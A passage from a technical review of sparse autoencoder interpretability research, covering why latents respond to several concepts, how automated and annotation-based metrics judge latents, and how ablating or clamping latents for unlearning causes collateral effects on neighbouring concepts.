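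A latent that covers one patch of a surface could likewise fire on texts that seem unrelated. If a model arranged contests on a surface by how physical and how fictional they are, one patch might include both real tournaments and Quidditch. This is speculation, because these studies didn't look for such a surface.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curves also explain why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different latents, since each SAE could divide the same curve at different points. This doesn't quite work for a simple circle. If two SAEs each had twelve evenly spaced latents, every latent would be within 15 degrees of one in the other SAE. Their cosine similarity would be at least about 0.97, so they would easily count as shared. The explanation requires surfaces with more dimensions, or latents that also include directions outside the circle.

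The argument from curves also counts more against a list of directions than against a list of concepts. A model could have a fixed list of concepts that included "month" and "year", each represented by a whole curve. Bhalla and colleagues themselves propose treating such shapes as the basic units. Peng and colleagues think this may be unnecessary, because small groups of ordinary latents in their SAEs recovered the shapes formed by dates and colours.

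### Overlap despite good reconstruction

A latent can still respond to several concepts even when the SAE reconstructs activations well. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) cites earlier work on this point and proposes that activations contain information about how concepts combine as well as which ones are present. For example, "surprise" means something different with "birthday" than with "diagnosis". A unit that responds to both "late" and "party" might represent a relationship between them, such as being fashionable. If so, some overlaps would carry information that separate latents for each concept would lose.

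To test this, Claflin added a component to an SAE that could use weighted sums and products of the latents' values. On one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, training the two together reduced the reconstruction error from 0.275 to 0.162. But most of the improvement seems to have come from the sums, which an ordinary decoder can also compute. In an earlier version, Claflin attributed 95.5% of the correction to the sums and said that much larger SAEs might learn some of these combinations. The products are better evidence for the proposal, but they contributed little. A lower reconstruction error also doesn't show why any particular latent responds to several subjects.

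### Useful without being unique

A dictionary can be useful even if it is one of many possible ones. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, and Leask suggests trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. A latent that responds to Quidditch as well as real tournaments may be better than one that doesn't for finding texts about competitions, but worse for removing Harry Potter from a model.

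Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that SAEs can be about equally useful while sharing few latents. They compared SAEs trained on 5 million, 25 million or 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, SAEs trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference and did about as well at recognising concepts from a single latent. But by a strict test similar to Paulo and Belrose's, only 29% of the latents in one BatchTopK SAE matched the reference at 50 million tokens, and only 2% did at 5 million.

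Part of the disagreement probably comes from incomplete training, since the matches increased with more data. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking whether a latent recurs before treating it as a scientific finding. Anyone claiming that a model has a concept of sports tournaments needs this check, though it is unnecessary for someone who only wants a working classifier.

The view would be less plausible if wider, well-tuned SAEs increasingly agreed with one another and kept general latents alongside specific ones. Peng and colleagues report signs of both. They found that many latents persist as dictionaries grow, and they saw general latents disappear and then return, including one for words beginning with "a". Their largest SAE also had latents for food, potatoes and hash browns, so the specific latents had not replaced the general one. When they compared SAEs trained on two embedding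 models, only about 11,000 of 131,072 latents (8%) had closely matching activations, but the models came from different developers.

Paulo and Belrose found the opposite trend on Pythia, where wider SAEs agreed less. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Peng and colleagues studied embedding models, increased the number of active latents with width, and didn't isolate the effect of the seed. A better test would be to train very wide SAEs on a language model from several seeds, at a carefully chosen L0. If tournament, tennis and Quidditch latents kept appearing together, it would be hard to argue that the boundaries between them were arbitrary.

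Convincing labels for latents wouldn't be enough to show that there is a fixed list of concepts to find. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Few of the latents were stable across seeds, but the latents' automated labels could still score highly.

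## How to find out what a latent responds to

Researchers usually judge a latent by the texts on which it fires most strongly, but these texts may not be typical of those it fires on. The table gives invented figures for a latent labelled "sports tournaments" that fires on 1,000 tokens in a collection of text.

| Latent's value | Firings | On sports tournaments | On Quidditch | On other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
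| Above 6 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 6 | 80 | 76 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 to 4 | 300 | 210 | 45 | 45 |
| Below 2 | 600 | 180 | 120 | 300 |

The 20 strongest firings are all on sports tournaments, so anyone who read only those would think the label was perfect. Over all 1,000 firings, the latent's precision is 49%. If we weight each firing by a typical activation for its group (7, 5, 3 or 1 for the four groups), tournaments account for 65% of the total activation.

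### Sampling the whole activation range

To fill in such a table, researchers need texts from every level of activation, which they can get by taking the same number from each group. They must then weight each group by its size when calculating the overall precision. In this example, a random sample of 20 firings would include about 12 from the weakest group, and it would miss a meaning that accounts for 5% of firings about 36% of the time.

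Bricken and colleagues checked a latent that responds to Arabic script in this way in 2023. Arabic made up 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, but the share ranged from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% when it was strongly active.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) sampled about 1,000 firings for each of several latents from an SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They had Claude 3 Opus grade how well each text fitted the latent's interpretation. Texts that produced weaker firings often still involved a related concept or a more general version of the main one, so a weak response to Quidditch would be unsurprising in a sports latent. But the researchers chose latents that were easy to interpret, so their results don't show how an average latent behaves.

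Templeton and colleagues doubt that very weak activations mean much. They found that setting activations below a threshold to zero can make a latent more specific without adding much reconstruction error. But a threshold changes only when a latent fires, so a mixed latent that no longer fired on spells would still add some wizarding content to the reconstruction whenever it fired on tennis.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test that covers the activation range without using labels, applied to a model that predicts protein structures. A judge sees five fragments, four of which activate the latent, and has to pick the one that does not. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The researchers ran six trials in each tenth of the range that contained enough examples, and counted a latent as interpretable if the judge was right at least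 half the time overall. Because the score is an average, a latent with one clear meaning in its upper half and no recognisable meaning in its lower half would score about 60% and pass.

### Labels written and scored by language models

Reading this much text for every latent in a large dictionary would take people too long, so language models usually write and test the labels. One model (the explainer) writes the label, and another (the judge) uses it to predict where the latent fires in new texts, as in the auto-interpretability score that Cui and colleagues used.

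*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes several forms the judge's task can take. In detection, the judge picks out the texts that contain a token on which the latent fires. In fuzzing, it gets texts with some tokens marked and checks whether the latent fires on those tokens. In simulation, which is older and needs more compute, it estimates the latent's value on every token, and the score is the correlation between the estimates and the real values.

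The choice of test texts can greatly change the score. Suppose that half the test texts activate the latent in the table, and that none of the others is about a tournament. Suppose also that the judge applies the label "sports tournaments" perfectly. If the activating texts come from the two strongest groups, the judge classifies 98% of the texts correctly. If they come from the whole range, it classifies only 74% correctly, although neither the latent nor the label has changed. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in automated scores to such pipeline choices, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) points to shortcuts in the structure of the test data.

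In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) set a stricter standard by asking whether a simple explanation is both necessary and sufficient for a latent to fire. The explanation "sports tournaments" would be sufficient if the latent fired on every text about a sports tournament, and necessary if it fired on no other text.

One way to test sufficiency is to write new texts from the label and check whether the latent fires on them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent whose existing label was "third-person singular verbs". Texts written from that label did not activate the latent, because it fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. The label was true of the texts that activated the latent but far too broad. This test is of little use for Quidditch, because new texts about sports tournaments would probably activate a tournament latent, whatever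 else it responds to.

### Ranking texts by activation

A random sample of text may contain no firings of a rare latent. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026), Zhang and Wang give the example of a latent that fires only on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would contain no firings about 90% of the time. The label "Socrates" would then get a perfect score, because the judge could correctly predict that the latent never fires in the sample. Methods such as fuzzing avoid this problem by deliberately including firings, but they can still miss the rarer of two meanings.

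Zhang and Wang propose a test called Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME). It divides texts into groups with low, medium and high activation for a given latent. A judge sees one text from each group, without the activation values, and ranks the three using only the latent's label. Guessing gives the right order one time in six. For 80 artificial latents, the researchers compared a correct label with one that reversed high and medium activation. The correct label scored higher than the reversed one for all 80 latents under DAME, but for at most 22 under tests based only on whether a latent fires.

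If a latent fires equally strongly on Socrates and Los Angeles, the label "Socrates" would score badly in this test, because the judge would often rank last a Los Angeles text that activated the latent most. The test is worse at catching weak second meanings. Given the label "sports tournaments", a judge would probably rank a tennis final first, a Quidditch match second and a spell third. If the latent's activations followed the same order, the label would get a perfect score even though the latent responded to all three.

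Zhang and Wang also think that some latents deserve more attention than others. They measure a latent's dominance by its average share of the total activation,

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)},$$

and compare the latents of more than 600 SAEs by dominance. The table gives the percentage of exact rankings for some types of SAE.

| Type of SAE | Most dominant quarter | Least dominant quarter |
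|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5 | 69.9 |
| TopK | 59.2 | 64.6 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6 | 66.5 |
| ReLU | 60.5 | 62.1 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7 | 58.0 |

The most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average across all the SAEs, and the other latents scored 64.1%. The gap is small, but on average it remained when the researchers asked for longer labels, compared latents that fire equally often, or changed the explainer and the judge. They suggest that their JumpReLU SAEs may show no gap because those SAEs had a high L0.

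A low ranking score can come from a mixed latent, an incomplete label or a weak judge. An experiment on 210 SAEs trained on artificial data avoids this ambiguity because it uses neither labels nor a judge. In these SAEs, the firings of dominant latents were less likely to stay within a single known concept. This makes it more plausible that dominant latents in language models are less pure too. The layer 4 tournament latent on Neuronpedia is probably not dominant, since it fires fairly rarely.

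Zhang and Wang also found latents that fire on different tokens but have nearly the same effect on the model's output. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired on 316 and 57 tokens respectively, with only 7 in common, but their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to the model's activations made the word "aim" more likely, by similar amounts. A dictionary could likewise have one latent for competition in sports reports and another for competition in fantasy novels, which might be labeled as two concepts even though they affect the output in nearly the same way.

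### High scores without learned concepts

If automated scores measure how well an SAE has found a model's concepts, they should be lower for a model that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this by comparing trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with versions that had random weights. They trained SAEs on each version, sampled 100 latents per SAE, and used Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and judge.

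In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were close to chance only in a control where a token received a different random vector each time it occurred. In smaller models, the trained versions scored higher. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

The overlap in the largest model is less mysterious than it sounds. A random network can still treat the word "match" consistently, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word, and a judge can easily predict where it fires. To measure how much a latent depends on particular tokens, Heap and colleagues used entropy,

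$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples. A latent that fires only on "match" has an entropy of 0. With logarithms to base 2, one that divides its activation equally between "match", "final", "cup" and "league" has an entropy of 2. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where we would expect more abstract concepts. It was generally lower in the random models.

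High entropy doesn't show that a latent is pure, because the control had high entropy at every layer and a mixed latent would spread its activation over more words than a pure one. Low entropy is still a useful warning that a latent may respond to only a few words. The tournament latent from the Harry Potter study may respond to little more than the word "match", and a good automated score for its label wouldn't rule this out.

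*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises part of the SAE rather than the language model. A classifier that recognised concepts from five latents did only 3–8% worse with SAEs whose encoder or decoder was random and stayed fixed during training than with fully trained SAEs. A version whose decoder directions could move slightly preserved the language model's predictions about as well as an ordinary ReLU SAE. Identifying texts about sport from five latents together is therefore weak evidence that training found a sport latent.

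### The audit of SAEBench

SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, combines many tests of SAEs, including an automated labelling score called AutoInterp. Mencattini and colleagues audited nine of its metrics using pairs of SAEs in which one matched or beat the other on both sparsity (L0) and reconstruction error, and beat it on at least one. They theorize that purer latents come with worse sparsity or reconstruction, so the SAE that does better on these two measures should be more polysemantic.

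AutoInterp contradicted this prediction in 89% of pairs of TopK SAEs for a Gemma model, rating the SAE with the better figures as more interpretable. An uninformative metric would contradict it in about half of the pairs. A test of unlearning contradicted it in 76%, absorption in close to 50%, and sparse probing, which agreed best with the theory, in 35%. For ReLU SAEs, every metric except the one for splitting tended to contradict the prediction.

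The audit relies on the theory being correct, so the 89% could be evidence against either AutoInterp or the theory's prediction. The theorem also concerns the best SAE possible within given limits, while the audit compares SAEs as trained. At a fixed width, fewer active latents normally mean a larger error, so an SAE with fewer active latents and a smaller error probably has a wider dictionary or better training. Since wider dictionaries hedge less, its latents may really be purer, in which case AutoInterp would be right.

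The disagreement among the metrics is more informative because it doesn't depend on the theory. AutoInterp and sparse probing rank many of the same SAEs differently, so at least one of them must be a poor measure of polysemanticity. Mencattini and colleagues suggest building future metrics on data whose concepts researchers control.

### Human annotations and edited images

One way to find out what a latent responds to is to use images, since people have already annotated large collections of them. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, by Jonas Klotz and colleagues, uses bird photographs annotated for 312 attributes and everyday scenes annotated for 80 kinds of object. The researchers trained SAEs on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and matched latents to the annotations.

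Their method can match several latents to one attribute. It chooses the latent that best predicts the attribute, sets aside the images that latent covers, and looks for another to cover the rest, usually stopping at three latents. Using several latents gave better matches than using one per attribute. The method also allows attributes to share a latent, as in the researchers' hypothetical example of yellow. But it predicts an attribute when any one of the matched latents fires, while a yellow head requires "yellow" and "head" together. A latent for yellow would also fire on a bird with yellow wings and a grey head, and adding a latent for heads would produce even more false matches.

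Even a good match doesn't show that a latent responds to the attribute itself, as it may respond to something that usually accompanies it. The researchers therefore used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, for instance from a plain breast to a spotted one, or to remove one kind of object from a scene. After checking the results, they had 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. Their score is

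$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether any latent matched to the added attribute fires, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same average for the removed attribute. If the right latents always switched on and off, the score would reach its maximum of $1 - (-1) = 2$ for birds. For scenes, where the researchers only removed objects, the maximum would be 1.

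Unlike the fuzzing scores, this score fell almost to zero for untrained SAEs. It also showed that latents in wider dictionaries can match the annotations more closely while depending less on the attributes themselves. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of birds, the matches improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply.

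The researchers also checked the latents matched to attributes they had not edited. These latents still switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes, which the researchers consider low. Flawed images may have caused some of these changes, since reviewers in a blind check rejected about 11% of the bird pairs that had passed an automatic filter.

Artificial data avoid flawed images and missing annotations. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, has 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions, with correlations and a hierarchy among the concepts. It measures each latent's precision and recall for its best-matching concept. But we can't tell from a precision of 90% whether the other 10% of a latent's firings fall on one other concept or on hundreds.

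### Wizarding without competition

To choose between the explanations of an overlap, we need to know whether the second meaning is similar to the first, often occurs alongside it, or is unrelated to it. Klotz and colleagues give examples from images. The four images that most strongly activated a latent matched to "sports ball" were all about tennis, but one had no visible ball. Balls and tennis occur together, so removing the ball from a picture would show which of them the latent responds to. A latent matched to "horse" also fired on a dog, which is similar to a horse. Latents matched to orange upperparts fired on birds with orange underparts, which suggests that they respond to orange more broadly.

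Quidditch is a poor test case for language models because it resembles a tournament and also involves wizarding. A spell cast with no contest in sight is more informative. The four explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Likely second meaning | Fires on wizarding alone? | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary too small or wrongly tuned | Often occurs with the first | Yes, if the mixture is strong enough | More latents or a better L0 separate the two |
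| Mixed latents are the best answer to the data | Often occurs with the first, or with a third concept that links them | Yes, if the mixture is strong enough | Separating them costs sparsity or accuracy |
| One broad meaning, narrow label | Similar to the first | No | The latent also fires on chess and baking contests |
| No fixed list of concepts | Any | Depends on the dictionary | Other widths and seeds group the texts differently |

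A response to wizarding alone would therefore count against the broad meaning "organised competition", but it wouldn't distinguish between the first two explanations. Researchers would have to retrain the SAE with other settings to see how much worse it performs when it separates the two meanings. If the second meaning were unrelated to the first and rarely occurred near it, none of the first three explanations would fit well. The cause could then be interference between directions in the language model, or a link that nobody has noticed.

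A latent that doesn't fire on a text about a spell may still respond to wizarding, because wizarding alone may not reach the latent's threshold, as in the first section's example. A better test is to add wizarding to a text on which the latent already fires. The table shows this test for the mixed and broad latents from that example and for the sport latent from the absorption example, whose encoder direction is $t - q/3$, where $t$ is competition and $q$ is wizarding.

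| Text | Activation | Mixed latent | Broad latent | Latent with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis final | $3t$ | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Tennis final between wizards | $3t + 3q$ | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Spells, no contest | $3q$ | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Adding wizards to the text raises the mixed latent's value, leaves the broad latent's value unchanged and lowers the value of the latent with absorption. Spells alone can't distinguish the broad latent from the one with absorption, since neither fires on them. Anyone with the SAE's weights can also read the pre-activation, which shows how far below the threshold an inactive latent is.

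Rewriting a real tennis report to include wizards also changes its style and vocabulary, so the test needs many pairs, including some control pairs that add another subject, such as cooking. If the model's directions for competition and wizarding overlap, even the broad latent's value will rise a little. In experiments on artificial data, *Beyond a Bag of Features* found that some latents that fired on one concept alone stopped firing when a second was present. A combination rarely activated a latent that neither concept activated alone. A latent that fires on Quidditch should therefore usually fire on competition or wizarding alone, and both are worth testing.

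Most results published so far are single cases, too few to show which kind of overlap is most common. The closest parallel in text is Peng and colleagues' "transform" latent, which fires on a question about autobots much as a mixed tournament latent would fire on a spell. Gemma 2 2B and its SAEs are public, so researchers could run a first test of latent 14344 from the Harry Potter study with a few dozen pairs of texts.

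## Why switching off a latent affects neighbouring concepts

Ablating a latent means removing its contribution from the model's activations while the model runs. Latent $i$ adds its value times its decoder direction, $f_i d_i$, to the reconstruction, so ablation replaces the activation $x$ with

$$x' = x - f_i d_i.$$

Switching off the latent changes nothing on a text where it doesn't fire, because $f_i$ is already zero there. Where it does fire, later layers receive $x'$ instead of $x$.

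The mixed latent from the first section writes along $0.8t + 0.6q$, where $t$ is the direction for organised competition and $q$ is the direction for wizarding. On a tennis final, the latent has a value of 1.4, so ablating it subtracts $1.12t + 0.84q$.

| Text | Before | Mixed latent ablated | Broad latent ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis final | $3t$ | $1.88t - 0.84q$ | $0.5t$ |
| Quidditch match | $t + 3q$ | $-0.28t + 2.04q$ | $0.5t + 3q$ |
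| Spell | $2q$ | $-0.16t + 1.88q$ | $2q$ |

Ablating the mixed latent lowers the amount of wizarding in the tennis final from zero to a negative amount. In the Quidditch match, the same ablation removes slightly more competition than the match contained, and about a third of its wizarding. Ablating the broad latent halves the competition in the Quidditch match and doesn't change its wizarding. Some competition remains because the latent's bias makes its value smaller than the amount of competition in the text.

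A collateral effect is an unintended change to a concept, so whether a change is collateral depends on the aim. Switching off the broad latent also affects Quidditch, which is intended if the aim is to remove all competition but collateral if the aim is to remove only real sport. The negative value for wizarding in the tennis final is a fault whatever the aim.

### Three causes of collateral effects

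Suppose a later layer reads the strength of concept $k$ along a direction $w_k$ of length one. Ablation changes that reading by

$$w_k \cdot x' - w_k \cdot x = -f_i\,(d_i \cdot w_k).$$

Either factor on the right can cause a collateral effect. The value $f_i$ may be above zero on texts that don't involve the target, because the latent fires on several concepts. The product $d_i \cdot w_k$ may differ from zero for a concept other than the target, because the decoder direction overlaps with that concept's direction. A third cause, which the formula doesn't include, is that later layers may use one direction for several purposes, so a change along it can alter parts of the output unrelated to the target.

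If someone ablates the mixed latent to remove wizarding, the model also handles tennis worse, because the latent fires on tennis too. Because of overlap, ablation can damage other concepts even when a latent fires only on its target, as with the Quidditch latent that had absorbed the sport direction.

Superposition can also produce overlap, even with a pure latent. If $t$ and $q$ have a cosine of 0.3, a later layer measures the competition in the Quidditch match as $1 + 3 \times 0.3 = 1.9$. Removing the whole wizarding component lowers this to 1. In one sense the new value is more accurate, since the missing 0.9 was interference. But if the later layers compensate for that interference, as they may have been trained to do, they would now underestimate the competition.

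### What later layers do with the change

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) switched off one latent at a time at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, in three types of SAE with about 65,000 latents each. They measured the change in the logits, the scores the model gives to every possible next token. Switching off a given latent always moves the layer 12 activation along the same line, and they tested whether the logits also move in a consistent direction from one text to the next.

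Latents rarely changed the logits in a consistent direction. One group of latents came from a benchmark that looks for latents controlling which country the model assigns to a city. Of the 10,632 with enough data to judge, only 25 changed the logits in roughly the same direction each time. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the type of SAE, had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions.

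Consistent effects were also rare among latents that were active during tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a made-up rule. Of 239 such latents, three had a consistent direction. This makes sense, because copying "apple" and copying "car" require the model to favour different words.

Ablating a latent can have different effects in different texts without causing collateral damage. Ablating a latent for France might make "Paris" less likely in one text and "French" in another, and both changes could be intended. Most of the latents fitted none of the patterns that Hoang and colleagues looked for, so the low counts partly reflect strict criteria. Their results make the third cause plausible but don't measure how much damage it does. They are also a reason for caution about the words that Neuronpedia lists for the tournament latents, because those words describe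 the decoder direction, and the effect of an ablation may differ from one text to the next.

### Damage from inserting the SAE

Some damage in ablation experiments may have nothing to do with the ablated latent. An SAE doesn't reconstruct activations perfectly, and many experiments pass its reconstruction to the next layer in place of the original activation. The next layer then receives

$$\hat{x} - f_i d_i = x - f_i d_i - (x - \hat{x}),$$

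which is missing the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, as well as the latent's contribution. Researchers can avoid this by adding the error back. They can also compare the ablated reconstruction with an unablated one, as Hoang and colleagues did when they measured changes in the logits.

The student project behind the Quidditch example, *Machine Unlearning Using Sparse Autoencoders*, did neither. It set the chosen Harry Potter latents to zero at one layer at a time and passed on the reconstruction. The table shows the resulting perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 18 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among 18 equally likely tokens.

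| Latents ablated | Wikipedia text without Harry Potter | First Harry Potter novel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4 | 26.9 |
| 439 at layer 0 | 284.0 | 243.6 |
| 180 at layer 12 | 54.1 | 137.6 |
| 200 at layer 25 | 39.2 | 46.5 |

Layer 12 was the only layer where perplexity rose more on the novel (about fivefold) than on ordinary text (about threefold). The write-up calls this minimal collateral damage, which seems to understate a threefold rise. After the ablation at layer 0, the model answered "Who is Harry Potter?" with repeated HTML tags and a question about healthy diets with a long string of "a".

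The write-up attributes the collapse at layer 0 to latents that Harry Potter shares with other subjects. That may be right, but reconstruction error could also have contributed, and the students did not measure it by running the model with the SAE in place and nothing ablated. The baselines are also only typical figures for the model. The effect of the tournament latent in particular is unknown, because the students ablated it together with all the others at layer 0.

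Another student project on Gemma 2 2B switched off one latent at a time, at layer 3, 20 or 25. The layer 3 latent was labelled as being about Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, but it also fired on "Harry Potter". Each ablation lowered a score for familiarity with the Harry Potter novels by about 95%. Each also raised the model's average loss on computer code, from 1.10 to between 1.37 and 1.42. Code seldom mentions either subject, so switching off three different latents is unlikely to have caused such similar increases. The SAEs' reconstruction error is a more likely cause, but this project also lacked a run with an SAE in place and no latent switched off.

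### Zeroing, clamping and conditional ablation

Setting a latent to zero is often too weak to remove knowledge. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small Gemma models forget hazardous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, they tested the models only on multiple-choice questions the models had answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options.

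Their first experiment used one latent in Gemma 2B that fires on text about natural selection and adaptation. One question was why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. With the latent set to zero, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 99%. The researchers then clamped the latent, replacing its value with a fixed negative number, $-c$, wherever it fired. The answer began to change when $c$ was between 10 and 15. At around 20, the model gave a wrong answer with more than 99% probability. Its accuracy on unrelated questions didn't fall until $c$ was above 30.

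Clamping changes the activation to

$$x' = x - (f_i + c)\,d_i \quad \text{if } f_i > 0.$$

This helps with incomplete removal, but it addresses none of the three causes of collateral effects and can make all of them worse. Faint firings matter much more than they do under zeroing, because the model gets the extra push of $c$ however weakly the latent fires. Suppose someone clamps the mixed latent to $-2$:

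| Text | Latent's value | Size of change, zeroing | Size of change, clamping | Activation after clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis final | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.4 | $0.28t - 2.04q$ |
| Quidditch match | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.6 | $-1.88t + 0.84q$ |
| Spell | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | $-1.76t + 0.68q$ |

Clamping changes the spell eleven times as much as zeroing does, but changes the tennis final only about two and a half times as much. A weak second meaning that hardly matters when researchers zero a latent can therefore matter a great deal when they clamp it. Researchers can instead multiply the latent's value by a negative number, which keeps changes to weak firings small but makes changes to strong ones very large. Farrell and colleagues found that clamping had fewer side effects than multiplying for a similar amount of forgetting, especially with several latents.

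Conditional ablation targets the first cause, a latent that fires on several concepts. Clamping is already conditional in a limited sense, since it only affects text where the latent fires. A stricter condition can depend on other latents. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) uses Gemma Scope latents for both steering and conditioning. In the running example, the mixed latent could be clamped only where a separate wizarding latent also fires. This would leave the tennis final unchanged, but it would still remove the concept of competition from the Quidditch match, because the condition doesn't change the decoder direction.

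Correcting for overlap requires changing the direction that is subtracted. To protect a concept $t$, one can subtract only the part of $d_i$ that is perpendicular to $t$. For the mixed latent this part is $0.6q$, so ablation would leave the competition component unchanged. It would still give the tennis final a negative wizarding component, since the latent fires there. One also needs to know $t$, usually from a classifier trained on labelled examples. Neither this correction nor a condition controls how later layers respond to the remaining change.

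Researchers can also avoid latents that fire too widely. Farrell and colleagues discarded latents that fired too often on ordinary Wikipedia text, with 1% as an example threshold, and ranked the rest by how often they fired on hazardous biology. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* adapts this procedure and gives 0.01% as an example threshold. The layer 4 tournament latent on Neuronpedia fires on about 0.25% of tokens. If it fired as often on the Wikipedia text, it would be discarded at the 0.01% threshold but not at 1%.

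### Side effects near the target

Farrell and colleagues removed a significant share of the hazardous knowledge from Gemma 2 2B by clamping 10 to 20 latents. They compared this with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model to disrupt its activations on hazardous text while preserving them on ordinary text. At similar levels of forgetting, clamping hurt performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, but seemed to raise the loss on ordinary web text less.

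The unrelated questions covered US history, geography, computer science and human ageing. These are reasonable tests of general damage, but their subjects are far from the target topic. A latent for natural selection probably also matters for harmless questions about evolution, and these tests wouldn't detect damage there.

The researchers also checked whether the decoder directions mattered. They used the original latents to decide when to intervene, but pushed the activations along the directions of random latents. In Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less of the hazardous knowledge and did more damage to ordinary text. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked about as well as the original ones. Clamping may therefore have worked in that model by disrupting it whenever biology came up, rather than by removing particular knowledge.

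Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, designed a test that looks directly at neighbouring concepts. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), they take a set of related classes of text and train a linear classifier for each one. They then pick the latents that contribute most to one classifier, set them to zero, and compare the loss of accuracy in that classifier with the loss in the others. A good SAE should damage only the intended one. To choose latents for class $k$, they use the score

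$$I = (d_i \cdot w_k)\,(\bar{f}_i^{\,+} - \bar{f}_i^{\,-}),$$

where $w_k$ is now the classifier's direction, and the second bracket is the latent's average value on texts in the class minus its average on other texts. These are much the same two factors as in the formula for collateral effects. A latent gets a high score if it writes along the right direction and fires mainly on the right texts.

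In tests on Gemma 2 2B that ablated up to 50 latents per class, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs scored clearly higher on TPP than ordinary ReLU SAEs. They also reached 80% of their final score after a tenth of their training, while the ReLU SAEs needed about a third. TPP's classifiers read the SAE's output directly, so TPP can detect latents that fire on several concepts and directions that overlap, but not side effects that arise in later layers. It also covers only the classes that the tester includes. If the set had football and tennis but no fantasy novels, a tournament latent could score well regardless of how ablating it affected Quidditch.

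*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) applies the test to Gemma 3 4B, comparing an SAE with a training-free method that represents each concept by groups of the model's own dimensions. Removing one group was not enough, but removing enough of them was as clean as using the SAE, and removing the largest number was cleaner. Clean removal therefore doesn't seem to depend on finding a single latent for the concept.

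### Rejecting latents that overlap

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) presents PISCES, a method that uses SAE latents to edit a model's weights. PISCES breaks the output directions of the model's neurons into latents, gives negative values to the latents for the unwanted concept, and puts the rebuilt directions back into the model. It edits only directions in which those latents are strong, because every reconstruction introduces a small error.

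The researchers chose latents by the output words their decoder directions favour, first automatically and then by hand. To remove Greek culture, they kept a latent that favoured "Greek", "Greeks" and "Greece", and rejected one that favoured "Greece" alongside "Italians", "Spaniards", "Egyptians" and "Tajikistan". They also discarded any latent whose removal clearly lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

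This check can detect decoder directions that overlap with other concepts, but it is less likely to detect a latent that fires on many subjects while promoting words from only one of them.

The evaluation covered 11 concepts on Gemma 2 2B, with 50 questions about each. It also included questions about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* and Marvel for Harry Potter. The table gives scores after erasure as a percentage of the original model's.

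| Concept removed | Latents used | The concept itself | Similar subjects | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 5 | 4.5 | 78.5 | 97.3 |
| Golf | 9 | 3.8 | 85.3 | 100 |
| Uranium | 7 | 36.8 | 91.8 | 100 |
| Guns | 17 | 8.0 | 64.5 | 84.9 |

When the researchers erased Harry Potter, the model lost about a fifth of its score on similar subjects but less than 3% on MMLU. A test on a distant subject, like the one on US history, would have missed most of this damage. The researchers had judged all five latents to be about Harry Potter, so choosing obviously broad latents doesn't explain the loss. Some of the wrong answers came from neighbouring subjects. After they erased golf, for example, the model answered a question about the cup on a golf course by describing the pocket of a pool table.

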